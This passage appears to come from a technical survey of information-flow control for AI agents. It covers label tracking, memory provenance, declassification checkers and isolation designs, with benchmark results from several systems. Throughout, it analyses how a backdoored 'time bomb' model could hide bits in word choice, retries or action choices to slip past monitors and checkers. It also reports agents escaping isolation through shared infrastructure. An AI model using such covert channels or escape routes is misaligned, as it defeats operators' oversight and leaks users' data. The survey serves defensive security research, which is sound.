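FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner decide what to do as it goes. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner fetches the emails as a variable, has a quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to the messaging tool as another variable. The decision to send stays trusted, although a malicious email could still distort the summary. The planner can also read a variable's contents, but this raises the label of its context and restricts its later actions.

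FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may then let the planner act on that answer because it carries at most one bit. This makes it hard to smuggle in instructions, but it protects much less against a planted trigger, since the answers to eight such questions could convey the time bomb's whole state. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark runs.

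They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with malicious instructions planted in the data. Without policy checks, GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions with a basic planner and 21 with FIDES. With checks, it carried out none with either. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent remain useful. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

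| Setting | Basic planner, no checks (%) | Basic planner, with checks (%) | FIDES, with checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The averages are about 84%, 42% and 50%. FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools can run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better.

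Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their finding that no attacks succeeded therefore depends on the labels being right. The attacks also used readable instructions, not hidden state.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports new runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Across two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them. Few attacks succeeded even without the checks because about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan.

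Kolluri and colleagues improved on FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could take them into account. Their agent, Prudentia, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals overall. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the user can judge only what she sees in the email, and her endorsement also makes any hidden state in it trusted.

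### What FIDES leaves open

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record and books a clinic visit only if the patient has a certain diagnosis. The booking can reveal the diagnosis without mentioning it. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would, in effect, prohibit any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. A hostile model could exploit this gap to send eight bits by choosing eight times between two harmless calls that an outsider can see.

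FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls, so the time bomb's advice to buy a fictional cryptocurrency would reach the user. An operator can add a check on replies, and *SPA* (2026), a later design, checks everything the user sees.

These systems also trust the planner's own model. This matters less for secrecy, because a text's label depends on what the model read, not on how it behaved. It matters a great deal for integrity, because FIDES counts the model's weights as trusted, even if fine-tuning has planted a behaviour in them. A compromised model with a clean context can therefore take any action that the policy permits in a trusted context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as untrusted and relying only on the components around it, including those that carry and enforce the labels.

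### A proof for programs that call a model

Labels protect only the information flows that the system tracks. Garby and colleagues found that a version of Fenton's trick worked on CaMeL, which raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans from an ordinary Python loop outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit, and enough retries can leak the whole secret.

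Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal model of computation based on functions, with commands to send a prompt, receive a reply, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value has a label, and a conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the conversation's label, and nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label.

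For example, suppose a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program tells the model to change x to true. Finally, it asks for x. LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to write to the public conversation from inside the branch that depends on the secret. Raising the conversation's label there wouldn't be enough, because when the secret is false the program skips the branch, the conversation stays public, and the answer "false" reveals the secret.

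The main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that she sees outcome q for each. Some runs never finish, or stop at a policy check, so either set of probabilities may add up to less than 1. Strict noninterference would require μ = ν. The theorem requires only that some ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν for every outcome. Since the smallest such ω takes the larger of the two values each time, this is equivalent to

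Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1.

Suppose one secret leads to "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Another leads to "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 40% of the time, and a run that never finishes 10% of the time. The larger probability of "yes" (60%) and the larger probability of "no" (40%) add up to 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If the second secret instead led to "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, the total would be 1.2, which the theorem rules out. When every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

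Garby and colleagues proved this for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to leak secrets.

The guarantee still allows a run to leak information by whether it finishes. LLMbda brings the agent's retry loop inside the language, but a company's job scheduler that restarts failed runs would be outside it. The theorem compares final results, so it doesn't cover how long a run takes. The guarantee also depends on the developer labeling data sources correctly and putting a check wherever data leaves the system.

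The proof also assumes that the model is memoryless in Lampson's sense. In LLMbda's semantics, the probability of each reply depends only on the current conversation. If the provider's service remembered earlier conversations, the proof would no longer apply to the system.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of CaMeL without checks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to endorse data, no attack succeeded, but Qwen3.7-plus's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its large lead over CaMeL with checks may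 come partly from looser rules. The test was also small, with 16 tasks run three times each.

### Can a system ignore inputs that made no difference?

The whole-context rule can label a reply confidential even if the model did not use the confidential document. Suppose one document in twenty is confidential, and a session loads twenty at random. The chance that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so most replies would be labelled confidential. When outputs return as inputs, this over-labelling accumulates, which is known as label creep.

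*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. The system first generates a reply from the full context. It then removes the documents with the more restrictive labels and measures how much less likely the same reply becomes. If the drop is within a set tolerance, the system runs the model again on the reduced context and returns the new reply with the less restrictive label. In tests with an agent, the resulting label was less restrictive in more than 85% of cases than the one the model predicted when asked.

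Those tests didn't include a model that was trying to hide its use of a document, and the test of influence would be easy to fool. Suppose a model hides eight bits from a secret document in a reply of 400 tokens, and without the document it would write each of the 256 possible codes equally often. Removing the document makes the reply 256 times less likely. But the system measures perplexity, which averages the change over the tokens, and

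256^(1/400) ≈ 1.014.

The perplexity rises by only 1.4%. A tolerance wide enough for ordinary differences would probably allow that increase, even though the reply contains the time bomb's whole state.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence more directly. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent part of the input and estimates how much information about those changes reaches the output. In one example, a job applicant's CV contained an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributed 82 bits of flow to that instruction and 27 bits to the employer's criteria. Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that, in the limit of very small changes, the measure doesn't underestimate the flow.

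A hidden code may respond only to large changes. Suppose a number s in the input is +1 if a company paid its wages and −1 if it missed them, and the model writes a hidden 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ˢ). If both cases are equally likely, the output reveals 0.999 bits about the wages. But a small change in s around either value barely affects the output, so with changes of variance 0.01, the GIF measure is only about 0.00003 bits. The proof is correct, but it doesn't limit what the model reveals when one fact replaces another.

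GIF was also worse at detecting leaks than planted instructions, even when nothing was deliberately hidden. Given the correct labels for the sensitive text, its average AUC was 0.64 to 0.75 for leaks of private data and 0.75 to 0.91 for planted instructions in AgentDojo, depending on how many high-ranking tokens it considered. In the full system, another language model then classifies each flow as acceptable or not, so the system can detect unacceptable flows but can't guarantee that it will catch them all.

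The second run in Siddiqui and colleagues' method protects the secret document much better than either measure of influence. The model writes the new reply without that document in its context, so the reply can't contain hidden bits from it, even if the test was wrong about the first reply. Keeping the first reply and only relaxing its label would lose this protection.

The result of the test can still leak some information. If the test passes, an outsider sees a public reply, and if it fails, the system withholds the reply as secret. A hostile model could therefore send one bit per test by choosing whether its first reply obviously depends on the secret document. An operator can close this channel by deciding which documents to leave out before the model reads any of them.

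## Do the guarantees last when outputs are stored and read again?

The LLMbda proof covers one run of a program, but an output stored in a file, a database or somebody's inbox can be read by a later run. That run can enforce the output's label only if the storage keeps the label with the text, nobody can forge either, and the software that loads the text reads and applies the label.

The label has to be stored outside the text, where the model can't edit it. If the label is part of the text, for example a "confidential" heading, a model can drop it when summarising the text or copy it onto something else. Most of the places where people keep text have nowhere to store a separate label.

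### Where a memo loses its label

Suppose a finance agent reads a company's private accounts and an email from a supplier, then writes a memo about cash flow. Under the whole-context rule the memo is confidential, because of the accounts, and untrusted, because of the email. The memo then makes four moves:

| Where the memo goes | What happens to its label | How a later session would probably treat the text |
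|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | It survives only if the memory software saves it | As the agent's own trusted notes, if the label is gone |
| A shared repository | The repository records the author and date but not the label | As an internal, trusted file |
| A colleague's copy-and-paste into a chat | The clipboard carries only the text | As part of the user's request |
| A public web page | Nothing remains | As public and untrusted |

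*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a case where protection is lost when data is stored. An agent saves a confidential sales forecast in its memory, and three days later another session puts the forecast in a report. Labels that exist only in the running program disappear when the first session ends, so the second session has no labels to check.

Even if a label is saved, the next program may not be able to use it. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that memory stores, tool runners and policy engines come as separate packages with incompatible labels. They sketch an attack in which a malicious comment on a code change passes into a reviewing agent's summary and then into memory. A deployment agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as trusted and releases the attacker's code.

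Copy-and-paste does the most damage to integrity, because it can turn untrusted text into trusted text. *SPA*, for instance, assumes that whatever the user types is a genuine request. Text read back from the web page gets the right integrity label again, because agents distrust web pages anyway, but the secret has already leaked by then.

An operator could treat all unlabelled text as confidential and untrusted. That would be safe, but it would cover nearly everything employees had written, and an agent that had read any of it could no longer send messages outside the company.

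### Keeping the label with a stored result

*SPA* solves the first of these problems, for an agent that serves one user over a series of requests. It stores each result with a label and a short description of the value. When a new request arrives, the planning model sees the descriptions but not the values, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. An ordinary program then works out the label each step would have and rejects the plan if a step breaks a rule. A stored value can enter the plan only through an explicit retrieval step, which restores its label.

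For example, on Monday a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's false account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The plan retrieves the account number with its untrusted label, and the checker blocks it from reaching the payment tool. Because the planner gets only one attempt per request, the design also avoids the leak through repeated attempts that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

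The checks follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgement, but they rely on the operator having labelled the sources and tools correctly. They also block a lot of legitimate work. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, turning on the label checks cut the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. The researchers then split each task into a conversation of two to five requests, so that later requests needed earlier results. In this version, the checks cut the rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because legitimate tasks often require acting on outside information.

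Storing the labels did not make old results much harder to use. When an earlier request had saved the needed result, a later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

The attack results are less informative, because attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks. They succeeded in 0.2% of the multi-request runs with the checks on, and in 0.6% when the researchers turned the checks off and showed the planner the stored values. In two of the runs counted as successes with the checks on, the checker had rejected the plan. The attack was designed for single requests and rarely carried over to a later one. The case for *SPA* therefore rests mainly on its design.

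The design also lets the planner carry hidden state between requests, because it writes the descriptions and reads them again later. A planner with a planted behaviour could record in their wording what it had learned from the user's requests, such as missed wages or a tax lien, and so build up the state of a time bomb. *SPA* does not try to defend against a model that misbehaves of its own accord.

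### Signing an entry and recording its ancestry

A stored label is only as reliable as the store. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects memory entries with digital signatures. Whoever writes an entry signs the text and its label with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. The system also adds each entry to a log. Altering or deleting an old record changes a summary value for the whole log, so an attacker can't rewrite the history without detection.

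A signature shows who wrote an entry but not what the writer had read. If an agent summarises a malicious web page, the agent signs the summary, and the signature is perfectly valid. Ouyang and Hou therefore also record which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote the new one. Each of these parents p gets a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry c. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and the new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

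trust(c) = max {trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ}.

An entry counts as trusted if none of its parents exceeds the threshold. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks the levels of the entries the action is based on.

In a test of three scripted attacks, all three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and signatures with ancestry stopped all three. In a separate test, one session summarised an outside vendor's document into memory, and a later session saw only the summary. With signatures alone, the later session sent the attacker's email, but with ancestry the software blocked it.

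Tests on live models gave weaker evidence, because the models often ignored the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex carried it out in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, but with so few trials the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%. MemLineage adds negligible computing time, about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and less than 0.1 milliseconds to verify one.

The signatures and the log give near certainty as long as the keys stay secret. The ancestry is equally mechanical if every parent gets a weight of 1, which is the whole-context rule again and is the setting behind the three-attack result. The weights become estimates when a second model assigns them, and then the label can get lost in three ways:

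- The software fails to record a parent. Pasted text has this effect, because it arrives with no recorded ancestry.
- Other material in the context pushes the untrusted parent's weight below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a weight of 0.2 was enough to let the attack through.
- A long chain of summaries weakens the link. If the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each summary, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, and the final summary counts as trusted.

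Hidden state would probably go undetected in the same way, because the second model scores how much a parent influenced the meaning of the new entry, and eight bits hidden in the choice of synonyms hardly affect that meaning. An operator worried about hidden state should therefore set every weight to 1 and accept the drawbacks.

Ouyang and Hou measured that drawback on 13 sensitive actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, and the whole-context rule allowed none. They recovered nine by using separate rules for each argument of a tool call. Under these rules, the payee may come from a verified bill but not from an outside note. The rules still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. However, the untrusted note stays in the context and can influence whether the agent pays or which of several verified bills it picks. With eight bills, that choice can convey three bits.

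### Estimating afterwards what influenced what

NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, instead audits an agent's logs after the agent has acted. It saves labels with the data the agent stores and reloads them when a later session retrieves that data. For each sensitive action, it checks the action's arguments for text copied from each labelled source, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained nothing relevant.

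NeuroTaint and FIDES were tested on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contained a real flow from a labelled source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. FIDES found 54.0%, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. The comparison of false alarms is rather unfair to FIDES, which blocks a forbidden path as a precaution whether or not anything harmful travelled along it. But FIDES also missed 92 real flows, some because its labels were lost between sessions.

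NeuroTaint saves and reloads its labels mechanically, but it relies on similarity thresholds and a model's judgment to decide whether a flow is real. It raised false alarms on 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. At that rate, if only one flow in 100 were real, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Cai and colleagues also exclude hidden messages from their threat model. Asking what the agent would have done without the source could in principle expose a hidden message, since this removes any hidden marks along with the rest of the source. However, the auditing model would have to predict how the agent reacts to a code that the auditing model can't read.

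### Two sessions with the same label

None of these systems would block a time bomb that collects its evidence from one manager's accounts. Her sessions all carry the same label, so state can pass between them without breaking a rule, even if the software stores and signs that label correctly.

To catch this flow, a text's label has to include where the text came from. Each session gets its own compartment, and the label lists every compartment that contributed to the text. Thursday's session may then read Monday's memo only if a rule permits it. Twenty sessions form 190 pairs of an earlier and a later session, so in practice the operator would write rules for types of session rather than for each pair. For example, one rule might let any finance session read an earlier finance session's approved monthly report.

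A compartment for each task needs fewer rules than one for each session, but sessions within a task can still share state freely. The right size for a compartment depends on where a trigger's conditions could accumulate. A single "finance" task could easily meet all eight of the time bomb's conditions, while no single task is likely to if tax, payroll and loans are separate.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, has the closest existing mechanism. Messages between an agent's processes keep their labels, and a message has to fit the "receive domain" that the operator has set for the receiving task. An agent therefore can't remove a label from data by passing it through a helper process. But the labels identify only the customer and the person concerned, so an operator would have to add the session. In *SPA*, an operator could define compartments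 as labels, but the full set has to exist when the system starts, which suits a fixed list of tasks better than an endless series of sessions.

Compartments require someone to approve flows that previously needed no approval, and they give the operator a list of transfers between compartments to limit or inspect. They don't remove hidden bits from a report that a rule allows through.

### Label creep in a loop

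Compartments also make labels longer, and in a loop the labels never get shorter. Suppose a company has sales figures, a staff file and a merger plan, each with its own label, and its agents share a store of notes. Each session reads one source and the latest note, then writes a new note:

| Session | What it reads | Label on the new note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales figures | Sales |
| 2 | Staff file, note 1 | Sales, staff |
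| 3 | Merger plan, note 2 | Sales, staff, merger |
| 4 | Sales figures, note 3 | Sales, staff, merger |

The fourth note may contain only sales totals, but a reader must still be cleared for all three sources. Every later note that builds on it will carry the same label. Labels combine in the same way as the time bomb's hidden state. Each label is a bit, the join is an OR, and no bit ever returns to 0.

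Sessions that choose among older notes delay this but not for long. Suppose a store starts with 100 notes, five of them restricted, and each session reads five notes at random and adds one. The new note is unrestricted only if all five were, which has probability u⁵ when a share u of the store is unrestricted. By the time the store has grown by a factor of r, the share is roughly

u = (1 + (0.95⁻⁴ − 1)r⁴)^(−1/4).

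The first new note has a 23% chance of being restricted. When the store reaches 200 notes, a new note's chance is about 85%, and at 400 it is over 99%. The original 95 unrestricted notes are still there, but they are getting old.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can slow label creep. The simulated agents had memory and permanently took on the label of anything they received. The simulation covered more than 9,000 artificial tasks, each a set of interdependent tool calls. The researchers measured the loss of usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

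Direct connections helped most, because when a message passes through other agents, each of them takes on its label and spreads it further. Across nine layouts, denser connections went with smaller losses, with a correlation as strong as −0.96. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the loss was about five percentage points larger than in an ideal layout when everything went through a central coordinator, and about three points larger in a ring.

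Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context then held less. But all connections between agents need monitoring, and their number can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the loss, without adding connections.

Even the ideal layout, in which agents had a direct link whenever one needed another's results, lost some usefulness. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss and that such systems need a way to lower labels. That conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions, since a label that never falls must eventually interfere with useful work. The comparison of layouts is more informative, although the simulation used no real model and a policy would not always block a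 call made under a sensitive label. The simulation also measured each task separately. With a shared store, each task would start with the labels left by the last one, so the loss would probably be greater.

### Letting text out

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised relaxation of a label so that data may flow further. It can also let hidden bits escape, because the new label applies to the whole text, including anything the approver didn't notice. When the text comes back as input, later sessions treat it as clean, and its label no longer connects it to the secret.

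The simplest method is to ask a person for approval. A manager can see whether a letter to a supplier mentions the merger, but she can't see eight bits hidden in the choice of products it lists. Human approval therefore puts no limit on hidden information. It also tends to get worse as label creep increases the number of requests, because people who approve dozens of texts a day read them less carefully.

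One-shot releases make each approval much narrower. In Agent libOS, an approval covers one exact text, one recipient, and particular versions of the sources, and it expires after a single use. The original keeps its label, and permanently lowering that label requires a separate right from the operator. But the approval covers every character of the text, so any hidden bits arrive intact. Zhang also accepts that the system can't stop the recipient from forwarding the text, after which it may return without a label.

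Another option is to let a model decide. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system where ordinary code intercepts every attempt an agent makes to write or share something. If the recipient has no clearance, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to persuade it.

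FlowSeal worked well against people who tried to trick an honest agent. In one attack, someone shares a page of true and invented facts about a patient and asks the agent to delete the errors. The entries the agent leaves in place reveal which facts are true, even though the agent has written nothing. A strong defence based on instructions to the agent leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items in this attack, while FlowSeal leaked 2.3%. Across all the attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

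The checking model makes the system usable. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that approved everything, leakage in another of the attacks rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they used a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal was also over-cautious about legitimate sharing. When data owners were willing to consent, its agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% or more under the other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

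Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". Hidden state falls within that exception. A letter about products looks unrelated to a merger plan, so the checker would probably pass it even if the choice of products encoded details of the plan. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can get past the checker and that someone could split a fact across several harmless-looking messages. A blocked agent can reword its text and try again, which would help a hostile agent. If the checker misses 2% of bad texts and its errors are independent, at least one of ten attempts will get through 18% of the time.

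Agent libOS gives its optional checking model a smaller role. The model can object to a release or send it to a person, but it can't approve one that the fixed rules would refuse. This seems better where hidden state is a concern, because a mistake by the model removes only an extra layer of protection.

Of these methods, only fixed formats limit the hidden bits directly. If only a record with 64 possible values may leave the merger session, each release carries at most six bits, even if nobody recognises the code. However, the supplier gets an order form instead of a letter that could explain the order, which is a loss when the explanation matters.

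In a loop, the limit applies to each release, so the bits add up. One six-bit record a week can carry 312 bits in a year, which is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key that the company never changes. The operator can also cap the total by combining a fixed format with one-shot releases. Four releases of six bits each can reveal at most 24 bits about the merger plan through the contents of the records, however many times the records return as inputs. A 24-bit cap is too small to leak the whole key, but it is three times what the time bomb needs.

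## Which system designs cut the loop, and what do they cost?

Labels and release rules manage text that returns to a model. An operator can also build the system so that less text returns, or none. Each of the four rules that Lampson gave after memorylessness suggests a way to do this. He applied them to programs that the confined program calls, but a model's output can reach a later session through programs and people that the model never called, so the rules have to be extended to everything that reads the output.

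| Lampson's rule | Design for a model's outputs |
|---|---|
| Total isolation | No session reads anything that an earlier session wrote |
| Transitivity | Every model and tool that reads an output works under the same restrictions |
| Masking | The caller fixes the form of the answer, lists the permitted answers, or recomputes the answer |
| Enforcement | Ordinary software outside the model applies the rules |

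### Starting each task from nothing

Under isolation, each task starts from the same approved files, and the operator destroys the session's notes, logs, caches and temporary files when the task ends. This works against every code, including codes hidden in meaning, because nothing remains for a later session to read.

A reset blocks only the paths that the operator controls. The user keeps the answer, since that was the point of the task. If an employee pastes last week's answer into a new session, that output becomes an input again.

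Isolation can also fail when the isolated parts share equipment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI got past their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wiping each agent's workspace is not enough if the agents share a server that keeps files between tasks.

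The main drawback of cutting the loop is that the agent loses continuity between sessions. It can't finish a job that is too long for one session unless a person describes the progress so far, and it may keep trying a fix that has already failed. If the person bases that description on the agent's last report, some of the report's meaning gets back into the agent's input.

### Deletion has to reach the copies

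An operator who keeps some memory may want to delete part of it later. Agents often store summaries alongside the original records, and deleting a record leaves its summary in place. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect. They planted random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' past conversations, let an agent store the conversations, deleted the strings in several ways, and tried to get the agent to reveal them.

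When the agent had also stored a summary of key facts, deleting only the raw record left the string recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. With no deletion, it could be recovered from the summaries about as often (21% and 20%). Three other methods cut recovery to zero: writing a new summary from the cleaned record, deleting the string from every copy, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker.

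The deletion test used only 50 conversation histories. It also counted only exact copies of the string, so it would have missed a secret reworded in the summary. Chen and colleagues did not look for traces in caches or in the numerical indexes that agents use to search their memory.

The three successful methods are not equally good at removing hidden state. Redaction requires the operator to know what to redact. If a model with a planted behaviour writes a new summary, it could read the state from another document and put it back in. Dropping every affected summary entirely is safer, but it also loses the useful facts.

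The number of copies matters too. If each of five summaries has an independent 20% chance of preserving some content, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Under the OR rule, one surviving copy is enough to restore a bit. Thorough deletion therefore requires a record of which texts the agent derived from which, including copies in backups and other people's folders.

### Keeping model-written text out

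An operator can refuse to load old outputs instead of deleting them. The simplest way is to keep a provenance record: the software that runs the model logs a fingerprint of each output, and the software that prepares a new session rejects any text with a matching fingerprint. A fingerprint of the whole text fails if anyone changes one character. Matching short passages would catch partial copies but not translations or thorough rewrites. The operator's log also doesn't cover models that other companies run.

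A watermark travels with the text. The software slightly favours certain tokens in a pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise. Salem and colleagues regard some watermarking as a form of induced implicit memory, since the text carries hidden information that someone put there on purpose. Like other codes in the wording, most watermarks survive copying but not paraphrasing:

- In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paraphrase by another model cut detection to 34.9% of marked texts from OLMoE and 57.0% from DeepSeek.
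- *VOW* (2026) found that none of the schemes it evaluated stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Its own detected fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts.
- *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing erased every mark that two common schemes, KGW and Unigram, had initially detected. It also erased 58 of 59 marks from a version of Google's SynthID. That version had a false-positive rate of 5.4%, so a filter based on it would discard some human writing too.

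*PASA* (2026) ties the watermark to the meaning of the text instead of the individual tokens, and was more robust than two earlier methods designed to survive editing. Under heavy reordering, those methods detected only 11.5% and 13.5% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Suppose a session loads twenty passages, five of which were written by a model and then paraphrased. At the two detection rates in *WoE Wrote It?*, a filter would catch all five only 0.5% or 6% of the time. These misses matter less than the rates suggest, because a paraphrase thorough enough to erase the watermark would usually also erase any state hidden in the wording. The text the filter misses is therefore dangerous mainly if its hidden state is in the meaning.

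When the filter works, it also removes text the system needs. If a model wrote a quarter of a company's code, a coding agent that may not read model-written text can't see that quarter. It probably can't run the tests, and it can't see how its change would affect the rest of the program.

### Confining everything that reads the output

Under transitivity, outputs can circulate as long as everything that reads them is also confined. An agent's report might stay in a sealed workspace, along with the model that summarises it, the index that makes it searchable, and whatever they produce. Confinement fails if one of these tools posts its results on a company dashboard. It also fails if someone reads the report and repeats it elsewhere, because software can't confine a person.

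CaMeL is a small version of this design. It keeps untrusted text in a quarantined model, away from the planner. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the dual-LLM pattern, which is meant to prevent a feedback loop between the two models. The loop can still form outside the system, for example when the system sends an email based on untrusted text and a later session reads that email directly.

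One-way flow relaxes transitivity by applying the Bell-LaPadula rules to stored text, so that text can move only into stores at least as restricted as the one it came from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) orders the labels from untrusted to internal to confidential and has a program check them before anything enters memory. Its example is a research assistant that learns one scientist's crystallography methods, saves them in a shared playbook, and later reveals that scientist's unpublished plans to a colleague who asks what the group is doing. Under one-way flow, the methods would stay in a store that the colleague's sessions can't read.

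This stops state from returning to lower levels, but sessions at the same level can still pass it to each other. An operator could go further and let each session read only from lower levels and write only to higher ones. With three levels, a chain could then include at most three sessions.

Even one-way flow would not prevent a time bomb, because it limits the length of a chain of sessions but not how many sessions the last one can read from. Eight internal sessions could each record one sign of financial trouble, and a single confidential session could read all eight reports. The trigger would probably be more reliable than in a chain of eight sessions, because each bit is passed on only once.

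Allowing text to move only from untrusted to confidential stores protects secrets, but it also lets outsiders' text reach the most sensitive sessions. Bhattarai and Vu therefore add a separate barrier between the part of the system that reads untrusted material and the part that acts.

This design disadvantages people at the lower levels. For example, if an agent working on confidential code finds a fault in a public library, it can't tell the library's maintainers without a special release.

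### Choosing from a short list

A customer can't work out a model's answer in advance, as she could with a bill, but she can often list the answers she would accept. If the model must choose from a list of n answers, its choice carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 32 answers at most five.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed restricting the answers of an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and that some message could persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. If the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can instead allow any shorter answer.

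Short answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but the two oracles could cooperate to produce a harmful ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting a question this way only if the operators can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. They also require each oracle's objective to include only the reward for its current answer.

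Those conditions limit the incentive to cooperate but do not limit the number of bits. If the second session can read the first answer, a planted behaviour can combine the two regardless of the reward. Schroeder de Witt's argument raises a further problem, because the shortest dangerous message may be a single bit, and no useful list is shorter than that.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary agents. Its quarantined agent may pass on only restricted types of data, such as a choice from a prewritten list, and never free text. It may return several values at once, so the designer has to add up the bits they carry. Twenty choices among four options carry up to 40 bits, five times what the time bomb needs.

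Short lists of allowed answers suit tasks such as sending a support ticket to the right team or deciding whether an invoice matches an order. They are unsuitable for drafting a letter or writing a program, because someone has to think of every useful answer beforehand.

### Recomputing the output

Another form of masking removes the freedom to choose an answer's wording without restricting the answer itself. A language model's software normally picks tokens using random numbers generated from a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the software should have picked. Researchers call this inference verification.

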